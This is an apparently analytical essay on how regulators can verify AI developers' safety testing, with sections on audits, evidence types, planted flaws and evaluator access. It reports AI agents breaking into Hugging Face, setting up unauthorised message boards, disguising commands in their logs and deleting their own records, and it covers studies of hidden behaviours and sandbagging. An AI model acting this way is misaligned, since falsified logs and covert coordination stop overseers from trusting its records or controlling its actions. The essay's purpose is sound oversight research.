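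| Hacking finding | Roughly the same as the previous version | "High" capability, below "Critical" | Reached an alert level, but below the threshold |
| Changes after the final tests | None | None | Some, which Google described |

The sheets on biology and hacking don't give the hours worked by any human red team. Anthropic's eleven experts could have spent 44 hours in total (four hours each) or 1,760 (20 eight-hour days each). A regulator would want to know which, because a finding that the model was "weak on new approaches" means much more after the longer test. The figure of about five hours in Anthropic's hacking section is an estimate of how much human work the model completed in an attack simulation that would take a person more than ten hours, not a record of the time spent on red teaming.

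Companies describe their automated tests much better than their human testing, probably because software counts tokens automatically, whereas human testers have to record their hours. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 made 16 attempts at each challenge in one set of hacking tasks, and that external testers worked with limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens. A reader can compare these figures with AISI's results on larger token budgets to judge whether more computation might have raised the scores.

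Google's system card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, for details of its methods. Readers therefore have to work out which parts of that report also apply to the newer model.

OpenAI told the institute that it completed external testing only after "some period of broad internal use". It was the only company to disclose this sequence for its 2026 model. If the outside testers had found a dangerous flaw, OpenAI's own staff would already have been using the model for some time.

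### The break-ins of summer 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harsh test of how much these reports reveal. OpenAI had stated in its GPT-5.5 system card that it had no evidence that the model was prone to misaligned behaviour or autonomous enough to sabotage internal research. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found no sign that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models.

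Both statements may have been correct, because GPT-5.5 was not among the models that METR identified in the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to sell, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Developers write system cards mainly for models they release, so a regulator who read every card would have learned little about the research model. Several researchers inside the company knew more, and told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, two months before the attack.

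The attack began on 11 July. According to California's complaint, OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed it publicly later that month. The company said the agents were trying to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR read the agents' recorded reasoning and concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. What a developer would need to fix depends on which explanation is correct, and only OpenAI held the records that could settle the question.

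Two METR employees and a contractor spent a total of six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They published their report on 26 August.

| | METR's investigators | Readers of the public report |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' transcripts | About 1,300, with the agents' raw reasoning | At most 30 raw excerpts, and some paraphrases |
| Messages between agents | More than 70,000 messages and files | Selected examples and totals |
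| OpenAI's researchers | Interviews with nine | METR's account of what they said |
| The main model involved | No access | No access |
| Information OpenAI considered sensitive | Some | Whatever OpenAI chose not to redact |

OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation and excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on its own systems, and the company's response. METR therefore couldn't judge whether OpenAI should have noticed the attack sooner or whether its planned remedies would work, which may be the most important questions for a regulator.

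OpenAI at first gave METR only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this sample was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a larger one. To check the new set, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript containing each one. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message board activity. A regulator could check a developer's test records the same way if it had two sets of records that should match.

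In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its actions so that the record showed a different command from the one it ran. METR found only small, obvious experiments of this kind but couldn't rule out others. A model under test may have a reason to falsify its log if it expects a grader to read it. Legislators who require companies to keep test logs usually assume that only people who work for the company have such a reason.

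METR had six days to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for anyone to read in that time, so it gave most of the work to AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught a number of errors in their work, some only after a while, and acknowledged that it might not have noticed if the agents had lied.

METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. Its investigators said they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They acknowledged that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, writing under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for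 an independent investigation. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get, imposed by law if necessary.

That criticism is fair as an argument about future law, but OpenAI gave METR much more than any of the American state laws would have required. METR also kept the useful right to state at the top of its report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the report noting it. METR said OpenAI had not.

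METR had already documented dozens of other incidents at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. It wants companies to log these incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. The European Commission's enquiries and California's lawsuit have since put legal pressure on OpenAI to disclose more. There is still disagreement over how much outside reviews should reveal to the public. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an October Reuters article on "a fight over what gets made public".

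### New York City's audit law for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits but leaves much to the companies. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to choose whom to hire or promote have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell job applicants about the software.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio. Suppose the software recommends 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women. The ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7, which is below the 0.8 that American employment lawyers commonly treat as a warning sign. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the figure but, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, doesn't require the employer to do anything about the disparity.

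For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8.

These numbers don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. The audit duty applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for example, if the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each described its hiring process. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, might have decided the law didn't apply, or might have hidden a bad result. The title *Null Compliance* refers to this situation, in which an outsider can count the companies that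 comply but not those that don't.

Publishing an audit could also be riskier than withholding it. The maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day comes to $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit might help the other side win it. This may partly explain why the published ratios look so good. More reports appeared later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 44 public reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024, still few for a city of New York's size.

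The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recounts that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

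Cunningham and Witt (2026) add in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department knew it lacked technical expertise but didn't consistently ask the city's technology office for help. It also received very few complaints and never tested whether its intake system worked. It has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

### Whether AI testing laws have the same weaknesses

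An AI developer has less room than a New York employer to argue about whether a law covers it, because a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is more definite than the phrase "substantially assist". But outsiders can't measure a company's training compute. The Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had published no safety framework. A reader can't tell from this alone whether any of them has broken California's law or falls outside it, and the student investigators in New York had the same problem. The EU's notification duty reduces the problem, although a company that doesn't report its compute may still go unnoticed.

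Once a law applies, AI developers have more discretion over testing than New York's employers do. Local Law 144 prescribes a calculation, so audits are roughly comparable, whereas an AI developer can choose which attackers to consider, which methods to use and when to stop. A developer may also prefer not to know about a flaw, because a written finding could help a plaintiff. Texas's red-teaming defence partly reverses that incentive. Article 55 of the EU AI Act goes further than Local Law 144 by requiring developers to reduce the systemic risks they identify, but a developer that tests less thoroughly will identify fewer of them.

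Outsiders can detect flaws in a chatbot more easily than bias in hiring software, because anyone who breaks a chatbot's safeguards can post the evidence online, while a rejected job applicant usually can't tell whether the software was biased. However, a public jailbreak reveals a flaw in the model but provides little evidence of how hard the developer looked for it. The public also can't attack a model that a company uses only internally.

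AI regulators also have far fewer companies to watch than New York's department does, so the AI Office could read every Model Report it receives. But the department had all 32 audits and still missed most of the potential problems.

The Comptroller discovered this by giving the same documents to a second set of readers. Governments could check AI regulators and auditors in the same way, at much lower cost than retesting the models. In the EU, the second readers could use the confidential Model Reports and ask for more samples of the tests. In Illinois they might have only a redacted audit report, and in California they would have little beyond what the developer had published.

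## Which evidence would show that testing was thorough

A report of "no serious flaws" is slightly more likely to come from a token exercise than from a thorough one, so a regulator needs other evidence. The table ranks eight kinds from easiest to hardest to fake. The order is a judgement, and it matters only if the developer is willing to mislead, since an honest developer's signed statement may be accurate.

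| Evidence | What it can prove | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signed statement | A named person accepts responsibility for a claim | Almost nothing |
| 2. Summary of results | The developer committed itself to specific claims | A few days of writing |
| 3. Test plan fixed in advance | The developer didn't choose its pass marks after seeing the results | A few days of planning, and some flexibility |
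| 4. Staffing and compute records | How much effort went into the test | Little, if the developer keeps them from the start |
| 5. Complete logs | What the testers tried and how the model answered | Cheap to store, expensive to protect and read |
| 6. Transcripts that the regulator draws at random | How good a typical attempt was | A few days of an expert's time |
| 7. Re-running the tests | Whether the reported results were real | Skilled staff, computing time and the old version of the model |
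| 8. A second independent team | Whether the original testers missed flaws that others can find | About as much as the original test |

### Claims and plans

If the law punishes false statements, people have a reason to check the facts before signing, but a true statement can still reveal little. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. METR couldn't tell from this assurance how thorough OpenAI's testing had been.

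A summary can mislead even if every number in it is correct. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the success rate is 5%. Adding 9,000 attacks that cannot succeed lowers it to 0.5%, though the model is no safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when it makes sense to compare such rates between models, and according to Kaur, the necessary conditions rarely hold.

A testing plan can set the attacker's assumed skills, the hours, the languages and the rule for stopping, though it can't list a human red team's prompts in advance. An outsider should hold a dated copy. Even then, the developer could test in private first, see what the model passes, and file a plan that covers only those tests. The developer could also faithfully follow a weak plan, such as one that calls for two days of work by six contractors, but the regulator would at least see the weakness before the testing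 was over.

### Records of the work

Payroll, invoices and computing bills are harder to fake than a plan because other people hold copies. Testers' own estimates of their hours are less reliable. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on filters against jailbreaks, Anthropic estimated its red teamers' hours from the times of their queries and warned that the hours they reported in a survey might be too high. A regulator could similarly compare billed hours with query logs. If a tester bills 40 hours but sent queries in only 30 ten-minute blocks, the log accounts for five hours. The tester may have spent the other 35 reading and thinking, so the gap needs an explanation but doesn't prove fraud. Even an accurate count of hours wouldn't show how skilled the tester was.

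Logs can show the testers' skill, but only if the logs are complete. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, points out that tamper-proofing prevents changes to existing entries but does not ensure that every action is recorded. AI agents have also deleted their own records, sometimes without being asked, when this raised their reward. One remedy is for a server outside the testers' control to number every request. If the last request is number 10,000 and the log holds 9,400, then 600 are missing. This fails if some requests bypass the server. In Theodoro's simulations, when 5% of actions bypassed it, a 95% interval based on the numbering contained the true total only 0.2% of the time.

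A developer could also pad a log with thousands of plausible attempts written by a language model. A regulator can detect poor-quality padding by having an expert read a random sample of transcripts. If 5% of the log were junk, the chance of finding none in 59 transcripts would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%. So if the expert judges all 59 to be serious attempts, the regulator can be fairly confident that less than 5% of the log is junk. At 20 minutes each, the reading takes about 20 hours. The EU's Model Reports have to contain only five samples per evaluation, and the developer draws them. Even a good random sample can mislead, because 300 competent attempts in English don't test how the model responds in Portuguese.

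### Repeating the test

An expert can replay recorded attacks on a stored copy of the model. If the developer invented the recorded answers, the new ones will not match them, but genuine answers don't always match either, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In CAISI's hijacking tests, some attacks worked only after a few tries. A regulator should therefore repeat each attack many times and compare success rates.

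A model's answers may also depend on who is asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an inspector who repeats a test under a different identity might get different results. Even a perfect re-run of a weak test only confirms its weak result.

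Testing by a new team with its own ideas provides the strongest evidence of the eight. If the team finds a serious flaw in two days that the developer's testers missed in a month, the developer's testing was probably not thorough. A clean result is weaker evidence, because both teams may have missed the same flaws. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that anyone who works from the developer's list of harms will miss those not on it, and found harms in non-English prompts that English benchmarks missed.

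### Planting flaws

A regulator can measure how thorough a test is by having a trusted outsider hide flaws in a copy of the system and counting how many the testers find. In the supermarket chatbot, for example, the outsider might plant a flaw that makes it reveal the discount code when a user types an obscure phrase.

Suppose the outsider plants 20 flaws and the testers find 16. The detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 94%. If they found 80 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 71% to 87%. But 20 flaws are enough to show that testing was superficial. If the six contractors found only two of the 20, their interval would be about 1% to 32%, far below the other team's.

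The detection rate also gives an estimate of the real flaws that remain. If the testers found 12 real flaws as well, the estimated total is

12 / 0.80 = 15,

so they missed about three. Using the ends of the interval instead gives between one and nine missed, before allowing for luck in which real flaws they happened to find.

This calculation assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. If they are easier, the detection rate is too high and the estimate of missed flaws is too low. The same happens if someone leaks the list, if testers work harder because they know about the exercise, or if whoever plants the flaws shares the testers' blind spots. The estimate of missed flaws is too high if the planted flaws are harder to find than real ones, or if some of them don't work. If four of the 20 didn't work, the testers who found 16 found every planted flaw that did, and their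 detection rate was 100% rather than 80%.

Researchers have planted hidden behaviours in AI models to see whether testers can find them, though the testers were mostly AIs. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to disclose it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which had another AI write varied prompts.

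The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and much less often on models that had learned it from example conversations. A developer allowed to choose the planting method could therefore raise its own testers' score. Unlike real testers, the investigator also knew that there was something to find.

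Another practical problem is that some test models don't clearly show the behaviour they were meant to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, and only seven clearly did. Taylor, Black and colleagues tested human auditors in an exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). A team classified one of five models correctly after 160 person-hours, though the researchers caution that one team and ten models can't establish a detection rate.

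### Comparing two teams

The other method needs no planted flaws. Biologists use it to estimate how many animals there are by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

Suppose Team A finds 40 flaws, Team B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Team A found 12 of Team B's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, its 40 flaws imply a total of

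40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together, the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so they missed about 42. Chapman's version of the formula, which Theodoro describes as a correction for small counts, gives an estimated total of 97 flaws. Its usual 95% interval runs from about 65 to 129, so the teams may have missed between about 7 and 71.

The formula assumes that when one team finds a flaw, the other team is no more or less likely to find it. It also assumes that both teams test the same version, that every reported flaw is real, and that reviewers can recognise when the same flaw appears on both lists. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

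| What goes wrong | Example | Bias in the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The teams share notes | The overlap rises to 24, giving a total of 50 with only four missed | Too low |
| The teams divide up the subjects | The overlap falls to 6, giving a total of 200 | Too high |
| Reviewers overlook four matches | The overlap falls to 8, giving a total of 150 | Too high |
| Ten of Team A's findings aren't flaws | The estimate is 100, but should be 75 | Too high |
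| The developer repairs Team A's flaws before Team B starts | The overlap is zero | No usable estimate |

The most likely problem is that some flaws are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 200 flaws, 40 easy to find and 160 hard. Team A finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and Team B finds 45% of the easy ones and 7.5% of the hard ones. On average, Team A finds 24 + 16 = 40, Team B finds 18 + 12 = 30, and they have 10.8 + 1.2 = 12 in common. These are the same figures that suggested a total of 100. The teams missed 142 flaws rather than the estimated 42, and they couldn't detect the error from their lists.

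Theodoro found the same kind of silent failure when using the overlap between logs to estimate how many AI agents' actions were missing. Two similar logs tended to miss the same actions, and an interval based on them contained the true total in only 10 of 277 runs, after 23 others were excluded for technical faults. A method that also used a different kind of record, the system's final state, succeeded in 269. By analogy, two red teams that use the same automated tools would probably give a poor estimate. A team of human experts and a team using software might do better.

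Theodoro cites one use of the method on AI-run security audits of web applications. Nobody appears to have published a use of it on red teams that attack an AI model.

A related method could help a developer decide when to stop testing. The Good-Turing formula estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a new type of failure by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of tests. If six types have appeared once each in 2,000 tests, the chance is about 0.3%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often the developer checks it, and tries it on records of coding agents. A developer could promise in advance to keep testing until the limit fell below 0.5%. But the tests have to resemble real use, or differ from it in a known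 way. The method is therefore better for estimating the risk of accidents than of attacks, because attackers look for inputs that ordinary users would never type.

### How much an auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how honest the auditor assumes the developer is. Each level describes confidence in the audit's conclusion, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

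| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Length and rough cost | Feasible when, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Most of what the company says | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | That the areas it samples are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving it | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
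| AAL-3, high | That monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Very little, since it allows for a company that tries to cheat | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor might well miss token testing, because audits at this level can't detect gaps between a company's documents and its practice. An AAL-2 auditor reads samples of the test logs, interviews staff and reproduces some of the company's evaluations, and so should notice sloppy work or selectively chosen results. A company that fabricated its logs could still fool an AAL-2 auditor. AAL-4 would involve several audit teams, unannounced inspections and checks on computer hardware. Brundage and colleagues connect this level with the verification of arms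 control treaties.

Only AAL-1 is clearly established in practice. AAL-2 depended on better protection for trade secrets and on standard methods. Krywko reported in September 2026 that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. METR's investigation at OpenAI used some AAL-2 techniques, including interviews and internal records, but it lasted only six days.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit of one model can give a wrong picture of the company. An auditor who examined only OpenAI's public models in July 2026 would have missed the research model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

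### What external evaluators can see

The EU's Code of Practice says that external evaluators need adequate access but doesn't specify exactly what that means. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues tried to make this more concrete by proposing three access levels, each including everything in the level before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Prompts, answers and reasoning, with filters switched off if necessary | Retraining on the evaluator's own data, and the probability of each output token | Internal activity, and direct access to the filters |
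| The developer's own tests | Assertions about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Matching term in the Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

Charnock and colleagues base the match with the Code's terms on their own reading, and they note that following best practice may not be enough to comply. They consider AL1 the minimum for signatories and AL2 "clearly within reach". Practice has often fallen short of both. For example, external evaluators had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for about a week.

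An evaluator at AL1 or AL2 can attack the model very effectively but must rely on the developer's account of its own testing. Only AL3 includes the red-team transcripts that would show whether that testing was superficial. Transcripts are much easier to provide than access to a model's internals, so a regulator could reasonably ask for them at every level. Evaluators also need enough time, because a week is too short to make much use of AL3 access.

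### Who pays and who chooses

Under most current rules, the developer chooses and pays its evaluator or auditor, who may hope to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues fear that such audits could become the "rubber stamping" seen in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could be paid by insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry, rather than by the developer. Insurers have a particular interest in accurate results because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But there is little evidence on how well these payment arrangements work, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one. A regulator could sooner stop developers from choosing their own auditors by assigning them from an approved list, though developers would still pay.

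Other professions limit how much of an auditor's annual fees can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. AI has only a few large clients, so this limit would be difficult to meet and might have to be higher. Cooling-off periods, which stop people from moving straight between a developer and its auditor, pose a similar difficulty. Brundage and colleagues propose letting recent employees work as specialist subcontractors but not lead the audit.

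Accreditation could establish that auditors have the necessary skills, with separate endorsements for fields such as biosecurity. Somebody also has to check that accredited auditors do good work, because accreditation alone might only show that they had the skills when they were accredited. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after accounting scandals such as the one at Enron, does this for the auditors of listed companies. A similar body for AI could inspect audits, have another auditor repeat some of them, and withdraw accreditation.

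In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. This would address one complaint from Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, who told Krywko that auditors need access to people more than to documents. But Chiodo also expects evaluators who share an office and staff drinks with employees to find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators every few months and having different people write the final judgement would probably help. Amodei would let Anthropic redact sensitive material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. An auditor should at least be free to state publicly whether a redaction was justified, as METR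 has done.

Whistleblowers are a useful check on everyone else. For example, someone who emails a regulator that testers had only two days and nobody read their report could direct it to the right logs. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers and even rewards. But whistleblowers can be mistaken or bitter, and may see only part of the work, so their reports are better as a reason to investigate than as proof. A lack of such reports isn't evidence that testing was thorough.

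### Developers' objections

The most serious objection is that an evaluator could misuse an unrestricted model, and that a leaked log of successful attacks would show criminals how to repeat them. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can work through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises, with temporary accounts and a record of what they open. Staffing records and test plans rarely need these precautions.

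Companies also worry about trade secrets. Even the probabilities of output tokens can reveal details of a model's design, and an evaluator who works for several developers may carry ideas from one to another. Confidentiality agreements and dividing the work among different people reduce this risk. A secure computing environment can also hide the model from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

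A third complaint is delay. Twenty business days is a long time in this industry, and if the developer changes the model in the meantime, the evaluators will test a version that nobody will use. Developers can shorten the process by agreeing on standard contracts in advance and appointing one person to answer evaluators' questions. Much of the evidence in the ranking causes no delay, because developers can file a plan and keep logs alongside the testing, and a regulator can read transcripts after release.

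The shortage of qualified people is a harder problem. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, which would rule out most of today's evaluators. Brundage and colleagues hope to recruit academics, but they acknowledge that demanding too many audits too soon would encourage auditors to cut corners. A regulator could instead limit how much expert time it needs. It could collect plans, staffing records and logs from every developer, read a random sample, and send second teams only to developers whose records look weak and a few others chosen at random.

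Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can, if a developer refuses access without a good reason. Otherwise a company with unfavorable records would benefit from hiding them.

### What each regime can obtain

The table matches the evidence to the powers that officials and auditors have. Illinois's audits begin in 2028.

| Evidence | European Commission | California and New York officials | Illinois auditor | US and UK government testers |
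|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements and summaries | Yes | Yes | Yes | By agreement |
| Plan fixed before testing | Only if the developer made one | Only what the framework contains | Only if the developer made one | By agreement |
| Staffing and compute records | Yes, on request | Not routinely | If "reasonably necessary" | By agreement |
| Logs and random transcripts | Yes, if the developer kept them | Not routinely | If kept and "reasonably necessary" | By agreement |
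| Re-run or second team | Yes, but perhaps only after release | No | Unclear | By agreement |
| Planted flaws | No express power | No | No express power | By agreement |

The Commission is by far the best placed to check, because it can demand records or send in its own experts. Fortune (2026) reports that some people read the AI Act and the Code as implying a need for independent auditors, but the Commission can use these powers without settling that question. It would have more trouble with a two-team estimate. Developers normally repair the flaws that their testers find, so the Commission's team couldn't find the same flaws in the released model, and the overlap between the two teams' findings would be close to zero. The Commission would need the version that the developer's team attacked, which Regulation 2026/1755 doesn't mention.

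The evidence about testing that California's SB 53 routinely generates is the easiest kind to fake, although Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy. An attorney general can subpoena better records during a lawsuit, but has to suspect something first. In Illinois, the auditor may see good evidence that the state never receives.

None of these AI regimes requires a developer to file its test plan with an outsider before testing begins, to log every attempt, or to have its testers' detection rate measured. Requiring a plan would be easy, since financial supervisors already approve one before each bank's attack test. Requiring logs would be more burdensome, but New York's original RAISE bill came close to doing so. Measuring detection rates needs more research first, mainly on how to plant flaws that are as hard to find as real ones. No regime can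 yet obtain proof that a developer has handed over everything, because the auditing methods that might provide it don't exist.
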